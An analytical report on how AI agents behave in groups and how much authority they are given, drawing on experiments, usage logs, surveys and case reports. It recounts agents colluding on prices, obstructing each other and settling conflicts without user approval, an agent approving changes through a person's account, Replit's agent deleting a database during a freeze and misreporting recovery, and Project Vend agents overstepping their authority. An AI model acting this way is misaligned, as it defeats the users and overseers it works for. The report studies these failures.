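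Identical choices can also exhaust a shared resource. The Frontier Red Team asked agents to manage job queues on a system with limited bandwidth and gave them no other way to coordinate. The agents started background programs that requested a slot 30 times a second. In one run they sent 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs, about one for every 20,500 requests. A busy system would have rejected many requests anyway, so the ratio reflects the volume of requests more than the amount of work the agents lost. A cap on requests in the harness would have prevented the excess whatever the agents did.

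The team also ran a Bertrand pricing game, in which sellers of the same product each set a price and buyers choose the cheapest. If costs are equal, each seller gains by undercutting the others, which should push the price down towards cost. Three to eight agents played, each paying the same wholesale price and trying to maximise its own profit. When they could communicate privately, they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When they had no direct channel, they used a public listings board to match each other's prices to the penny.

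Anthropic counts both results as collusion. The first is clear because the agents wrote down their agreement. The second is less certain because honest competitors with equal costs would also charge the same price, but it would be close to cost. The gap between price and cost therefore distinguishes the two explanations. Either way, no agent disobeyed its principal. Pierucci and colleagues used this kind of case to argue for institutional alignment.

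### Five reviewers with one blind spot

Similarity matters most when agents check each other's work. Suppose a retailer has five agents review every large refund, and each misses a faulty one 20% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all five miss the same fault is

0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.00032,

or about 0.03%. If the five are identical and always make the same mistakes, the chance is still 20%. Out of 10,000 faulty refunds, the independent reviewers would let through 3 and the identical ones 2,000.

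Real copies fall between these cases, because they may see different text and because the software picks tokens partly at random. But even a modest shared weakness removes most of the benefit. Suppose 10% of faults are invisible to all five reviewers, and each reviewer independently misses 11.1% of the rest. Each still misses 20% overall. Together, the five miss almost exactly 10%, and adding another hundred reviewers would not bring that below 10%.

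Choosing different models helps less than one might hope, because different models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied more than 350 models, mostly through their answers to multiple-choice questions. On Helm, a public leaderboard with 71 models, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On a second leaderboard with 349 models, the figures were 42% and about 13%.

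When two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer more often if they came from the same company or shared an architecture. More accurate models also had more similar errors, even when their developers and architectures differed. A model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim, Garg and colleagues knew of no public link between the two. A reviewing model from a different supplier may therefore make the same errors as the model it checks.

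The 60% cannot be used directly in the reviewer calculation, because it measures how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong, while the calculation requires how often both are wrong. Some of that agreement would also arise without any shared training or design, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. A result more relevant to checking comes from Kim, Garg and colleagues, who used one model to mark the others' answers. It overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked their mistakes as correct whenever it made the same ones.

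### Facts that only one agent holds

A group can also fail when its members know different things and don't share them. Psychologists study this with hidden-profile tasks, which Garold Stasser and William Titus introduced in 1985. All members get some facts that favour a wrong option, and each also gets private facts. The right option becomes clear only when the members combine their private facts. They don't know in advance which facts are private.

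*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) gives an example in which four agents must choose where to evacuate people. All four know that West City and East Town have supplies or shelter, and that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to North Hill. One agent also knows that the river is just below the bridge to West City, and another knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. The other two know that a supply truck was heading for the tunnel to East Town and that a fire is blocking the truck. Together these facts rule out the bridge and the tunnel, which leaves the driveway to North Hill.

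In Anthropic's version, groups of four agents discussed two options and then voted, 400 times for each model. Groups running Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, and those running other models 17–36%. Most groups did worse than the 50% expected by chance because the shared facts misled them. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time, so the models were capable of the reasoning.

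People do badly on these tasks too. A 2012 meta-analysis, which *Consilience* (2026) summarises, found that human groups spent much more of their discussion on facts everyone knew than on private ones. Li, Naito and Shirado gave the same three tasks to people and to GPT-4.1. After discussion, human groups were right 38.5% of the time and GPT-4.1 groups 23.3%. With all the facts and no discussion, people were right 60.4% of the time and the model 73.3%.

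The same study tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Alibaba and Meta on 65 tasks. Groups averaged 30.1% accuracy, compared with 80.7% for one agent with all the facts. Neither a model's size nor its accuracy when working alone reliably predicted how well its groups did. Discussion also helped less in larger groups, adding 35 percentage points with three agents and less than one point with seven, though each of the larger group sizes was tested on only five tasks.

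Li, Naito and Shirado then changed how the agents communicated on 18 of the tasks. The table gives the share of correct decisions.

| How four agents communicated | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Free discussion | 3.7% | 17.3% |
| Another agent summarised each round | 24.1% | 71.3% |
| Each gave one or two facts and a reason to doubt the favourite | 80.0% | 72.7% |
| Each had to reveal everything in the first round | 92.6% | 98.2% |

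The agents could use the facts once they had them, so they failed because they didn't bring the facts into the discussion. In a separate test on three tasks, telling GPT-4.1 agents to share everything raised their accuracy only to 46.7%. In version D, the retailer would do better to have its software attach each subagent's unusual findings to that subagent's report than to ask the subagents to mention anything important.

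Making agents more willing to believe a lone colleague would help them on hidden profiles, but it would also make them easier to mislead. In another experiment, Anthropic had a listening agent choose routes based on reports from four scouts, one of which lied at a fixed rate. Nobody told the listener that a source might be unreliable, but it could work this out because the reports overlapped. As the lies became more frequent, Mythos 5 kept choosing correctly about 85% of the time, while the Sonnet models fell to 62%.

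### Three agents with incompatible instructions

The agents described so far had compatible instructions, or at least separate businesses to run. In Anthropic's next experiment, three copies of one model worked on the same server, and each had to rewrite the same program in a different programming language. At first, none knew that the others existed. The team ran the experiment 120 times for each model, for up to four hours each time.

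With every model, the agents soon assumed that the others were impeding them on purpose and began to obstruct each other. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. Most runs with Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models settled within two hours, and 98% of those with Mythos 5 ended in a truce. In some runs with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, the truce came only after one agent had won by force and then reversed what it had done.

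Agents that reach a truce may still fail their users. In many runs, the agents explained the conflict and asked for a person to step in, which left the decision with someone entitled to make it. In several runs with Mythos 5, they instead held a contest to see which version of the program performed best. The Rust agent proposed a criterion it expected to favour its own language, and the other two gave up their work when they lost. As *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* observes, two of the three users lost what they had asked for through an agreement that none of them had approved.

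A test of one agent could not have revealed any of this, because an agent alone on the server has no other agent to conflict with. But the researchers created the conflict by assigning contradictory tasks, and they gave the agents administrator access. The 98% figure describes what happens once such a conflict exists and doesn't measure how often one arises in ordinary use.

### Using one agent to forecast a team

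Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, tested the forecast. They gave each job to a single agent and to a team of one project manager and eight programmers, all running the same model. One job was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient.

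No program could do both. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, which puts the average at

(27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) / 100 = $1,445.

The builders therefore had to decide whether safety or cost came first. With Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's programs than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points with Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, but only 5 with Opus 4.1 and 1 with Sonnet 4.6. On a second job, a news recommender that had to balance readership against misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, 3 points, compared with 12 to 17 for the other four models. Someone who tested teams only on the recommender would have picked Mythos Preview as the safest model for the sepsis job, where it had the largest gap.

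Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of people in a group to leave a problem for someone else. The programmers kept to their own modules. Teams were less likely than single agents to test the whole program, to notice that it would harm patients, or to try to fix it when they did notice. Statistically, these three behaviours accounted for 84% of the sepsis gap but much less of the gap on the recommender. A language model labelled the behaviours after seeing how each run had turned out, which could have biased its labels, although it had to quote evidence for each one.

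Having the programmers review each other's work did not reliably help. The best remedy was to make one programmer responsible for the safety of the whole program, with authority to change any file, and to have the manager write down the safety requirements first. For version D, this suggests giving one agent both the job of watching total refunds and the permission to stop them.

In an earlier study, *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap and tested whether better models would close it. Teams and single agents wrote consulting proposals for ten ethically awkward business problems and built a sepsis program and a news recommender. With Opus 4.1, the teams did better on business goals but worse on Anthropic's published standards of behaviour. People who rated a sample of the proposals without knowing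 which system wrote them also scored the teams' proposals as less ethical, by 0.38 to 0.72 on a scale from 0 to 1. Replacing Opus 4.1 with Opus 4.5 nearly closed the gap on the proposals and the sepsis program but left it unchanged on the news recommender.

Group behaviour may still be predictable from observations of the group itself. In *Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together* (2026), researchers added a minority of agents that always argued for one decision. The group made very different decisions about alerts that a lone agent judged almost identically. But the researchers could predict how groups of 24 and 48 agents would respond by using a model fitted to the group's behaviour before they added the minority. A retailer could likewise run its 20 refund agents together on a sample of complaints before giving them access to real money.

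Such a trial has to last long enough for the agents to influence each other. Lee and colleagues described a kind of collective bias that *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2024) traces to the different memories agents form as they interact, so a trial that stopped after one round would have missed it.

### Staged settings and copies of one model

Most of these groups were copies of one developer's models in situations that researchers had designed to cause trouble. A hidden-profile task is designed to mislead the group, and most of the 65 tasks came from an automatic process that kept only tasks GPT-4.1 agents usually failed when they had partial information. *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* adds that Anthropic published its experiments as a blog post without a formal paper or code, so outsiders cannot easily repeat them. The experiments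 are good evidence that these failures can happen, but because the situations were staged, the results don't reliably indicate how often a retailer would see them.

Models from four other developers also failed to share private facts, so that problem is not limited to Anthropic's models. The gap in ethical conduct between teams and single agents may be, since Shen and colleagues found no consistent gap with GPT-4.1 or GPT-5-mini. However, neither model allowed a clean comparison. GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics even when it worked alone, which left little room for a team to do worse, and GPT-5-mini had trouble following the instructions for sending messages.

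Anthropic expects agents in the real world to behave less alike than the copies of Claude it tested, because they will have different contexts and will not all be Claude. This argument is reasonable for markets and other settings where agents working for different people interact. It is weaker for version D, in which one company's 21 agents may all share a model, a refund policy and nearly the same instructions.

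## Usage records and surveys: how much authority agents are given

Companies that run coding agents can see in their usage records how much people let an agent do and how often they stop it. Anthropic and OpenAI published such figures in 2026. The records cover real work rather than staged experiments, but most of that work is programming, and each company sees only its own customers. Surveys also cover firms that use agents for other work, but they rely on self-reported answers.

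### How long agents run before they stop

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on Claude Code sessions, which the researchers could follow from start to finish, and on a random sample of 998,481 tool calls that customers' own agents made through Anthropic's developer interface. The researchers could not reliably link those calls into sessions, so they analysed each call separately. A Claude model classified the records because privacy constraints kept the researchers from inspecting them directly.

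In Claude Code, a turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn took about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in autumn 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat while the number of users doubled. The rise was smooth across model releases, so better models probably don't explain all of it. Some users may have come to trust the agent with bigger jobs.

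Turn length is only a rough guide to an agent's authority. A faster model or subagents working in parallel shorten a turn without changing what the agent is allowed to do. An agent can also spend 45 minutes reading files without changing anything, while version C can pay a $190 refund in seconds.

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), a later dataset, gives similar figures. It contains almost 18,000 sessions, collected up to September 2026, from open-source developers who had agreed to publish their logs. In the Claude Code sessions, the median turn took about 20 seconds and the 99.9th percentile was 55 minutes. This doesn't establish that the longest turns are still growing, because the two studies cover different users. *AgentLogs* (2026), which presents a similar dataset, points out that SWE-chat covers only a few hundred repositories and favours successful sessions, since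 developers have to install a logging tool and save its records with their code.

### Approving less and interrupting more

Anthropic found that Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions let the software approve every action automatically in about 20% of their sessions. Among users who had reached 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the software more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users.

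The two increases are compatible, although they look contradictory. In version B, a clerk who sees a bad refund refuses to approve it, so there is nothing to interrupt. In version C, the clerk has to notice the problem while the agent is working and interrupt it. Interruptions therefore replace some refusals, so a higher interruption rate does not prove that people are supervising more closely. Researchers would have to count refusals too to find out.

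Many interruptions also have little to do with authority. In a sample of 500,000, the most common reason was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%). Another 17% came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% when the user already had enough help.

The figures for experienced users cover only accounts opened after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by mid-February had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have been more willing from the start to let the agent run. During the study, new users also had to change a setting to stop approving each action. Automatic mode is now the default in terminal sessions, so a repeat of the study would partly measure Anthropic's choice of default instead of users' trust.

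Baumann and colleagues found that users in SWE-chat interrupted 4.5% of turns but corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure after about 46%. Correcting an agent after it finishes a turn is often good enough in programming, because a developer can discard bad code before it goes into the product. Only 59% of the code that agents wrote in these sessions ended up in users' saved changes. Late correction would be a poor way to supervise version C, because its payments have already reached customers by the time the clerk reads about them.

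The studies differ on how often the agent asks for guidance. Anthropic found that Claude Code stopped to ask a question more often than users interrupted it, especially on complex tasks. In SWE-chat, it asked in only about 3% of turns, less often than users interrupted it. The difference may come from the users, the time period or how each study identified questions. While the difference remains unexplained, a retailer should not count on an agent to ask before making an unusual refund.

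### Actions that people cannot undo

In the sample of tool calls from customers' own agents, Anthropic classified 0.8% as irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. About 80% of all calls in the sample came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, and 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way.

The 0.8% is a share of calls, not of jobs. At that rate, if a typical job took 125 calls, it would include one irreversible action on average. The share also depends heavily on the kind of work. Software engineering made up nearly half of the calls, and it involves a lot of reading, editing and testing that people can reverse. Customer service and finance each accounted for no more than a few percent. If Version C looked up an order, fetched an earlier case and then paid, one of its three calls would be irreversible, a rate of 33%.

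The 73% is probably too high. When Anthropic checked the classifications against internal data, the model had sometimes labelled calls as involving a person when nobody was involved, but its labels of no involvement were nearly always right. The share of calls with a person involved also fell as tasks got harder, from 87% on the simplest tasks to 67% on complex ones. Approving every step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows, so people may be least involved in the jobs where an agent makes the most choices. But a customer's staff may review the results later, in a system that Anthropic can't see. Anthropic also couldn't tell whether an agent's financial trades were real or part of a test.

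### Who decides in a coding session

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) comes closer to measuring authority. It covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A classifier listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each to the user or to Claude. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to do and what counts as finished, but only about 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change and which commands to run.

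Claude also did more between messages when it did the planning. Each user message led to about 16 actions when Claude made over 80% of the planning decisions, compared with about eight when the user made over 80% of the execution decisions.

This division of labour may suit programming, where a person can test the finished program without having chosen how to write each line. With refunds, a retailer could make every planning decision and still leave all the spending decisions to the agent. "Settle these 400 complaints under our policy" is a planning decision, while choosing how much to pay each customer is arguably execution.

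The study also leaves out sessions that run without a person present, which Anthropic describes as a substantial share of activity. Agents probably have the most authority in those sessions, because nobody is there to answer a question or refuse an action.

### Big jobs and parallel agents

The move from chat assistants to agents has been uneven, according to OpenAI's records. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) compares the use of ChatGPT and Codex in the first half of 2026. Among people with individual accounts who had used either product in the previous 28 days, fewer than 1% had used Codex. The share was 17.3% among people with business accounts and close to 100% among OpenAI's staff.

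The names Codex and ChatGPT are an imperfect guide to what the two products do. In one week in June, 60.3% of Codex turns and 21.9% of ChatGPT turns called an external tool. Many of those calls may only have been web searches, and the figures don't separate these from state-changing actions.

OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) estimates that in May, 25.6% of individual Codex users made at least one request that would take an experienced person more than eight hours. OpenAI used a model to make this estimate from a sample of 0.1% of users, and calls it directional. It measures how much work people delegate, which can grow without any change in the agent's authority. For example, an agent that does a day's work on a draft for a lawyer has less authority than one that can send a one-line email to the court.

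In the week before 11 June, about two-thirds of both individual and business users outside OpenAI never had two Codex agents working at the same time. At OpenAI, only 10.7% of staff kept to one agent at a time, and 28.6% had five or more running together at some point. Johnston and colleagues think OpenAI shows what agent use may look like when there are few obstacles, but say it isn't typical. Its staff know the models well, have no usage limits and work for the company that sells them.

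### Thirty products on paper

A developer's usage records provide little information about rival products, but *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documents 30 agent products that were available at the end of 2025, selected from 95 candidates. To qualify, a product had to work with limited supervision, pursue complex goals, choose its own tools, change things on a computer and handle vague instructions. It also had to be popular or come from a major developer, and be ready for the public to use on general tasks. The general-task requirement excluded tools that only write code, but Claude Code qualified because people can use it for other work.

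The researchers rated autonomy on the five-level scale of user roles, from operator (1) to observer (5). They also looked for eight kinds of safety information about each product.

| Type of product | Number | Usual autonomy level | Safety information missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat applications with tools | 12 | 1 to 3 | 42 of 96 items (44%) |
| Browser agents | 5 | 4 to 5 | 24 of 40 items (60%) |
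| Enterprise agents | 13 | 1 to 2 during design, 3 to 5 in use | 69 of 104 items (66%) |

Enterprise agents have two ranges because a customer first sets up the agent and then leaves it to run. In HubSpot's product, for example, whoever configures an agent decides whether its actions need approval. Approval is the default, but an agent that starts automatically when a record changes can work without it. A single product can also span several levels, as ChatGPT Agent does among the chat applications. It ranges from level 2 to level 4 and asks for approval before it completes a purchase.

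Staufer and colleagues based the ratings on public documents such as manuals, websites and demonstrations. They did not test how the products behave or observe anyone using them, so a rating of 5 means that a product can run with its user only watching, but doesn't show how many customers allow this. The index also includes only products rated level 2 or higher, so it cannot show how much autonomy agents usually have.

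For 25 of the 30 products, the developer had published no results from its own safety tests, and 23 had no information about outside testing. Only four had a safety report about the agent itself instead of the model inside it. Four products that can act without supervision had no documented way for a user to stop them. A missing document does not prove that a safeguard is missing, and only four developers sent substantive comments when the researchers asked for corrections. Still, the least information was available about enterprise agents, the type of product most likely to handle a retailer's records.

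Companies may run more modest agents than these products allow. Anthropic cites a 2025 survey by Pan and colleagues, *Measuring Agents in Production*, which found that deployed agents tend to be simple and supervised by people.

### Approvals without a close look

Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers about how they supervise their coding agents. The survey ran in August and September 2026, later than most of the logs. Of the developers, 64% said they often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review. For individual types, the share was lowest for reading passwords and other sensitive files (21%) and highest for using the internet, outside services or connected tools (36%).

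People who checked the agent's code carefully were not much more careful than others about its actions. Of those who closely reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved some type of action without a close look, compared with 67% of the others. Chance could easily explain this difference. Developers who gave their agents more autonomy also tended to approve actions with less care, and Wu and colleagues found no sign that these developers compensated with other safeguards.

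A usage log would record each of these approvals as a human decision. But the agent often has the real authority, as in version B when the clerk is too busy to investigate. Anthropic's figure of 73% for human involvement may therefore include many such approvals. The survey also gives some support to Anthropic's more favourable reading, since 57% of the developers reported watching the agent's output and intervening when necessary.

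The developers wanted to keep more control over some decisions than others. About 65% wanted the agent to check with them before it changed critical, live or security-sensitive code, and 57% wanted it to pause when its instructions were ambiguous. Wu and colleagues cite an earlier survey of 448 developers at Microsoft, who would accept less AI autonomy in work whose outcome they were responsible for. By that reasoning, a clerk who has to answer for bad refunds would want to personally approve more of the refunds an agent handles than a clerk who doesn't.

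But the amount of autonomy depended more on the developer than on the activity. Differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation in their ratings, compared with 2.1% for differences between activities such as testing and planning. Two clerks with the same refund agent might therefore supervise it very differently unless the retailer sets a rule.

The sample is not representative. Wu and colleagues recruited through social media and a paid survey site. They kept 203 of 583 submissions after removing incomplete, duplicate and suspiciously fast ones, as well as five whose respondents identified themselves as bots or language models. Their autonomy scale also differs from the one in the AI Agent Index. Early testers found the five user roles hard to interpret, so the survey used a simple scale from close supervision to independent work.

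### What companies say about decision authority

*The Emerging Agentic Enterprise* (Ransbotham, Kiron and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of managers by MIT Sloan Management Review and the consultancy BCG, with 2,102 respondents in 116 countries. In spring 2025, 10% agreed that AI systems had decision-making authority, and 35% expected them to have it within three years. 14% said that AI systems worked independently of people, and 39% expected this in three years.

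The wording is vague enough that one respondent could count a system that pays $5 refunds as having decision-making authority, while another could count only a system that chooses suppliers. "AI systems" also covers more than agents. The rise from 10% to 35% is a forecast by people whose companies were often just starting with agentic AI. The report puts adoption of agentic AI at 35% of organisations, while the press release from BCG (2025) describes the same 35% as "already exploring" it.

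BCG also has an interest in the answers. It sponsored the research and employs three of the report's five authors. Because it sells advice on adopting AI, it stands to gain from the report's message that companies need to redesign their management for agents. The 10% could still be right, and a consultancy hoping to show rapid change would probably have preferred a higher number.

A newer BCG survey covers more people but doesn't measure how much authority agents have. According to Consultancy.com.au's *BCG: AI is reshaping jobs faster than companies are reshaping work* (2026), 47% of more than 11,000 workers in 14 markets said they spent more time managing and directing AI than doing the work themselves. Someone who spends the day asking a chat assistant for drafts could honestly say the same, so the figure is not evidence that half of all workers supervise agents.

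The 10% looks low beside the coding logs, in which Claude made about 80% of the execution decisions, but the survey is older and covers whole companies rather than people who had already chosen a coding agent. The survey also records the authority managers say their AI systems have, which may differ from what those systems do. If an employee turns on automatic approval, the agent makes choices that nobody reviews, yet a manager could truthfully answer that the company has given it no authority. Nobody has yet compared managers' answers with their own companies' logs, a comparison that would show how common this is.

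### How often agents start other agents

There is little usage data on agents creating other agents. The best figure comes from Baumann and colleagues, who found that in 48% of Claude Code sessions, the agent delegated at least one task to a subagent. The figure doesn't show how many subagents each session had, whether the user had asked for them, or what they could change, so a subagent that searches a folder counts the same as one that edits live code.

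The rate outside SWE-chat could be very different, because models vary widely in how readily they delegate. *SWE Atlas* (2026) tested agents on questions about large programs and gave each one a tool for starting subagents. Two Claude models used the tool in at least 96% of trials, and two Gemini models used it in about 1% or fewer. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), the prompts neither required nor forbade subagents, and the share of runs in which models delegated ranged from 0% to 74%. Even models from the same company differed, with Claude Sonnet 5 delegating in 61 of 100 runs and Claude Opus 5 in none. A retailer that switches models could therefore go from one refund agent to many without changing its instructions.

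OpenAI's figures on parallel agents don't settle the matter either. They count Codex turns that overlap in different threads, which mainly shows how many jobs a person has running. Someone running five separate jobs and someone whose single agent has started four others both have five agents at work, but their arrangements are very different.

### Permission without a recognised right

None of these studies checked whether an agent's permissions matched its decision rights. Even when a log records that a payment went through and that someone clicked "approve", it usually can't show whether that person was entitled to approve the payment or whether the manager had agreed to let the agent make it.

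An approval recorded under a person's name can come from an agent. *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow* (2026) cites a twelve-week study at a financial technology startup that required someone other than the author to review each change before it entered the main code. Of the 263 changes added under this rule, 71 (27%) were approved only by an agent using the technical lead's account. The software accepted these approvals because the account had permission to approve changes. A count of human approvals based on account names would have included all 71.

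A retailer could measure the mismatch with its own records. For each refund, its payment software would store which agent requested it, who or what approved it, the limit in force at the time and the manager's instruction that set the limit. An auditor could then count the refunds that the software allowed but no instruction covered. In version D, the record would also need to identify the agent that created each subagent, because the orchestrator might have given a subagent a limit that no manager saw.

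## Case reports of agents acting alone and in groups

Usage records show what many agents did, but rarely what they had the right to do. A case report describes one event in enough detail to compare the two. It can establish that something happens and in what order, but not how often, because people mostly write up events that surprised them. It also rarely shows which cause was decisive, because several things usually change at once and nobody repeats the event with one of them left out.

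The cases here range from a single agent to a group of about 1,200.

| Case | What the agents could change | What they were entitled to decide | Who arranged them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit's coding agent | A program and its live database | Nothing, during a freeze | Nobody had to, with one agent |
| Cursor's web browser | Shared code | How to build the browser | Engineers, and later planner agents |
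| Anthropic's C compiler | Shared code | Which task to do next, and how | One researcher |
| Project Vend's shop | Prices, discounts and refunds | Most sales, but not purchases | Anthropic and a partner firm |
| Hugging Face incident | Far more than OpenAI intended | How to solve their own test tasks | Nobody |

### A deletion during a freeze

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software companies, was building an application with Replit, a service whose agent writes and runs programs from plain-language requests. Lemkin had declared a freeze, so the agent was not supposed to change anything without his permission, but it deleted the live database. Fortune (2025) reported that the database held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies.

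The freeze existed only as an instruction, so the agent still had technical permission to delete the data even though it had no right to. According to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025), Lemkin tried again on 20 July to stop the agent from changing code. He concluded that Replit offered no way to enforce a freeze, and wrote that the agent had broken the new one within seconds.

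Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and called it unacceptable. Because the customer and the company agree on the main event, it is unusually well established for a story that began on social media. Masad announced that Replit would automatically separate the development database from the live one, and that it was working on a mode in which the agent could only chat and plan. According to Replit's current documentation, the agent's sessions now connect to the development database. The separation brings the agent's permissions closer to its decision rights, and the planning mode in effect turns the agent back into a chat assistant.

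Why the agent deleted the data is less clear. When Lemkin asked, it replied that it had panicked after its queries returned no results. A language model generates such an explanation the same way it generates any other text, so the reply is weak evidence of the cause. The agent also told Lemkin that he could not restore the database, but he then restored it. SaaStr later pointed out that the agent had no access to Replit's internal documentation on backups, so it may have guessed wrong.

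A retailer that wants its refund agent to stop paying refunds during an audit should therefore tell the agent to stop and also disable its payment tool.

### Equal agents, then planners and workers

Cursor, which sells a coding tool, reported in January 2026 that it had run hundreds of agents for about a week to try to build a web browser from scratch. In *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, Lin explains that Cursor's engineers had to reorganise the agents before projects this large became possible.

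At first all the agents had equal standing. Each checked a shared file to see what the others were doing, claimed a task and updated its status. A lock stopped two agents from claiming the same task, but some agents held it too long or failed while holding it. Twenty agents got about as much done as two or three, so waiting used up 85–90% of their capacity.

The engineers then removed the locks and had the software reject an update if the file had changed since the agent last read it. This was more reliable, but the agents began to avoid difficult tasks and make small, safe changes instead, and none took responsibility for making a whole feature work.

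The agents worked better with separate roles. Planners study the code and create tasks, and they can start sub-planners for specific areas. Workers complete the tasks without coordinating with each other. At the end of each cycle, a judge agent decides whether to continue, and the next cycle starts fresh. With this arrangement, the agents wrote over a million lines of code, and their changes seldom conflicted. The engineers had also tried an integrator to check quality and resolve conflicts, but they removed it because it delayed the workers, who could resolve conflicts themselves.

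Michael Truell, Cursor's chief executive, said the browser "kind of works" (Goldman, 2026, *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI*).

Cursor is the only source for how the agents behaved. It published the browser's code, so outsiders can judge the product but not the earlier arrangements of agents. Cursor also has a commercial interest, since it later offered customers a version of the harness it developed from this work, according to its *Expanding our long-running agents research preview*. Still, a company promoting its agents has little reason to invent two failed designs, so the sequence of events is believable.

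The cause is harder to establish because Lin does not report how much each arrangement produced on the same task. The version with planners and workers also added a judge and regular fresh starts, either of which could have helped. Lin writes that the prompts mattered more than the harness or the models, so better prompts might have made the equal agents bolder without any planners.

### Sixteen agents without a manager

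A month later, a team at Anthropic got good results without a planner. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how 16 agents running the model Opus 4.6 spent two weeks writing a 100,000-line compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a processor can run. The work took nearly 2,000 sessions and cost just under $20,000. The compiler can build the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, for three families of processor.

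Each agent ran in its own container without internet access. Carlini had turned off approval prompts, so an agent could run any command inside its container and add code to the shared project without asking a person. Each agent also chose its own next task and claimed it by putting a text file in a shared folder. If two agents claimed the same task, the version-control software made the second choose another.

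Carlini still did much of the organising. Some agents had standing jobs, such as removing duplicate code, making the compiler faster, criticising its design or writing documentation. The tests divided up the rest of the work until the agents reached the Linux kernel and all got stuck on the same bug. Carlini then wrote a new test that compiled most of the kernel with GCC, an established compiler, and only a random selection of files with the agents' compiler. Different agents then encountered different bugs and could work in parallel again, without Carlini having to assign the bugs.

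Locks worked for these 16 agents but not for Cursor's 20. This may be because Carlini's agents each locked a single task, while Cursor's seem to have waited their turn to update one shared file. Carlini's agents also had a long list of definite jobs from the tests, so none had to decide what the project needed next. The two projects used different models too, and it is unclear from the two accounts which difference mattered most.

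The figures for cost and sessions come only from Anthropic, but anyone can examine the compiler's code. *The Claude C Compiler* (Willison, 2026) links to a review by Chris Lattner, a leading compiler engineer, who was generally impressed. The compiler passes 99% of most standard test suites, but it relies on GCC for one step in starting Linux on common PC processors. The programs it produces with every optimisation on are less efficient than those GCC produces with every optimisation off.

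Carlini reports no run in which a single agent had the same budget, so these results do not show that 16 agents did better than one would have. The newer model probably explains much of the success, because when Carlini gave the project to earlier models, Opus 4.5 produced a working compiler that could not handle any large program.

### An executive for a shopkeeper

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a small shop in the company's offices that an agent called Claudius ran with help from the firm Andon Labs. Claudius lost money in the first phase, partly because staff talked it into discounts. For the second phase, Anthropic put another agent, Seymour Cash, over Claudius as chief executive. Claudius could set prices, deal with customers and collect payments, but it could not pay suppliers, so a person had to be involved in every purchase. Cash set sales targets and told Claudius that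 every financial decision needed Cash's approval.

After Cash took over, discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items halved. But refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and both cost the shop the full price of a sale. Cash had the formal authority to refuse Claudius's requests to treat customers leniently, and it refused more than 100. But it approved about eight times as many, so Claudius and the customers pressing it usually got what they asked for.

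Anthropic concluded that the executive agent was not much help and may have been a hindrance. It attributed this to both agents running the same underlying model and sharing many blind spots. In one case, an engineer asked Claudius for a contract to buy a large quantity of onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Both agents were ready to go ahead until another member of staff told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts.

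Two other changes helped more. Anthropic made Claudius look up prices and delivery times before it quoted them to a customer, which led to higher prices and longer but more realistic waits. It also added an agent called Clothius to design and order custom merchandise. Many of those products made a profit, which Anthropic partly credits to the clear division between the two agents' jobs.

Claudius also made mistakes about who held which decision rights. After a report of theft, it tried to hire a staff member as a security officer for $10 an hour, although it had no authority to hire anyone. During a vote on a name for the executive agent, Claudius announced that a staff member called Mihir had been elected as the actual CEO, and the people overseeing the project had to put Cash back in charge. A retailer that appoints an agent to approve refunds should therefore record that appointment in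 its software, where a persuasive customer can't change it.

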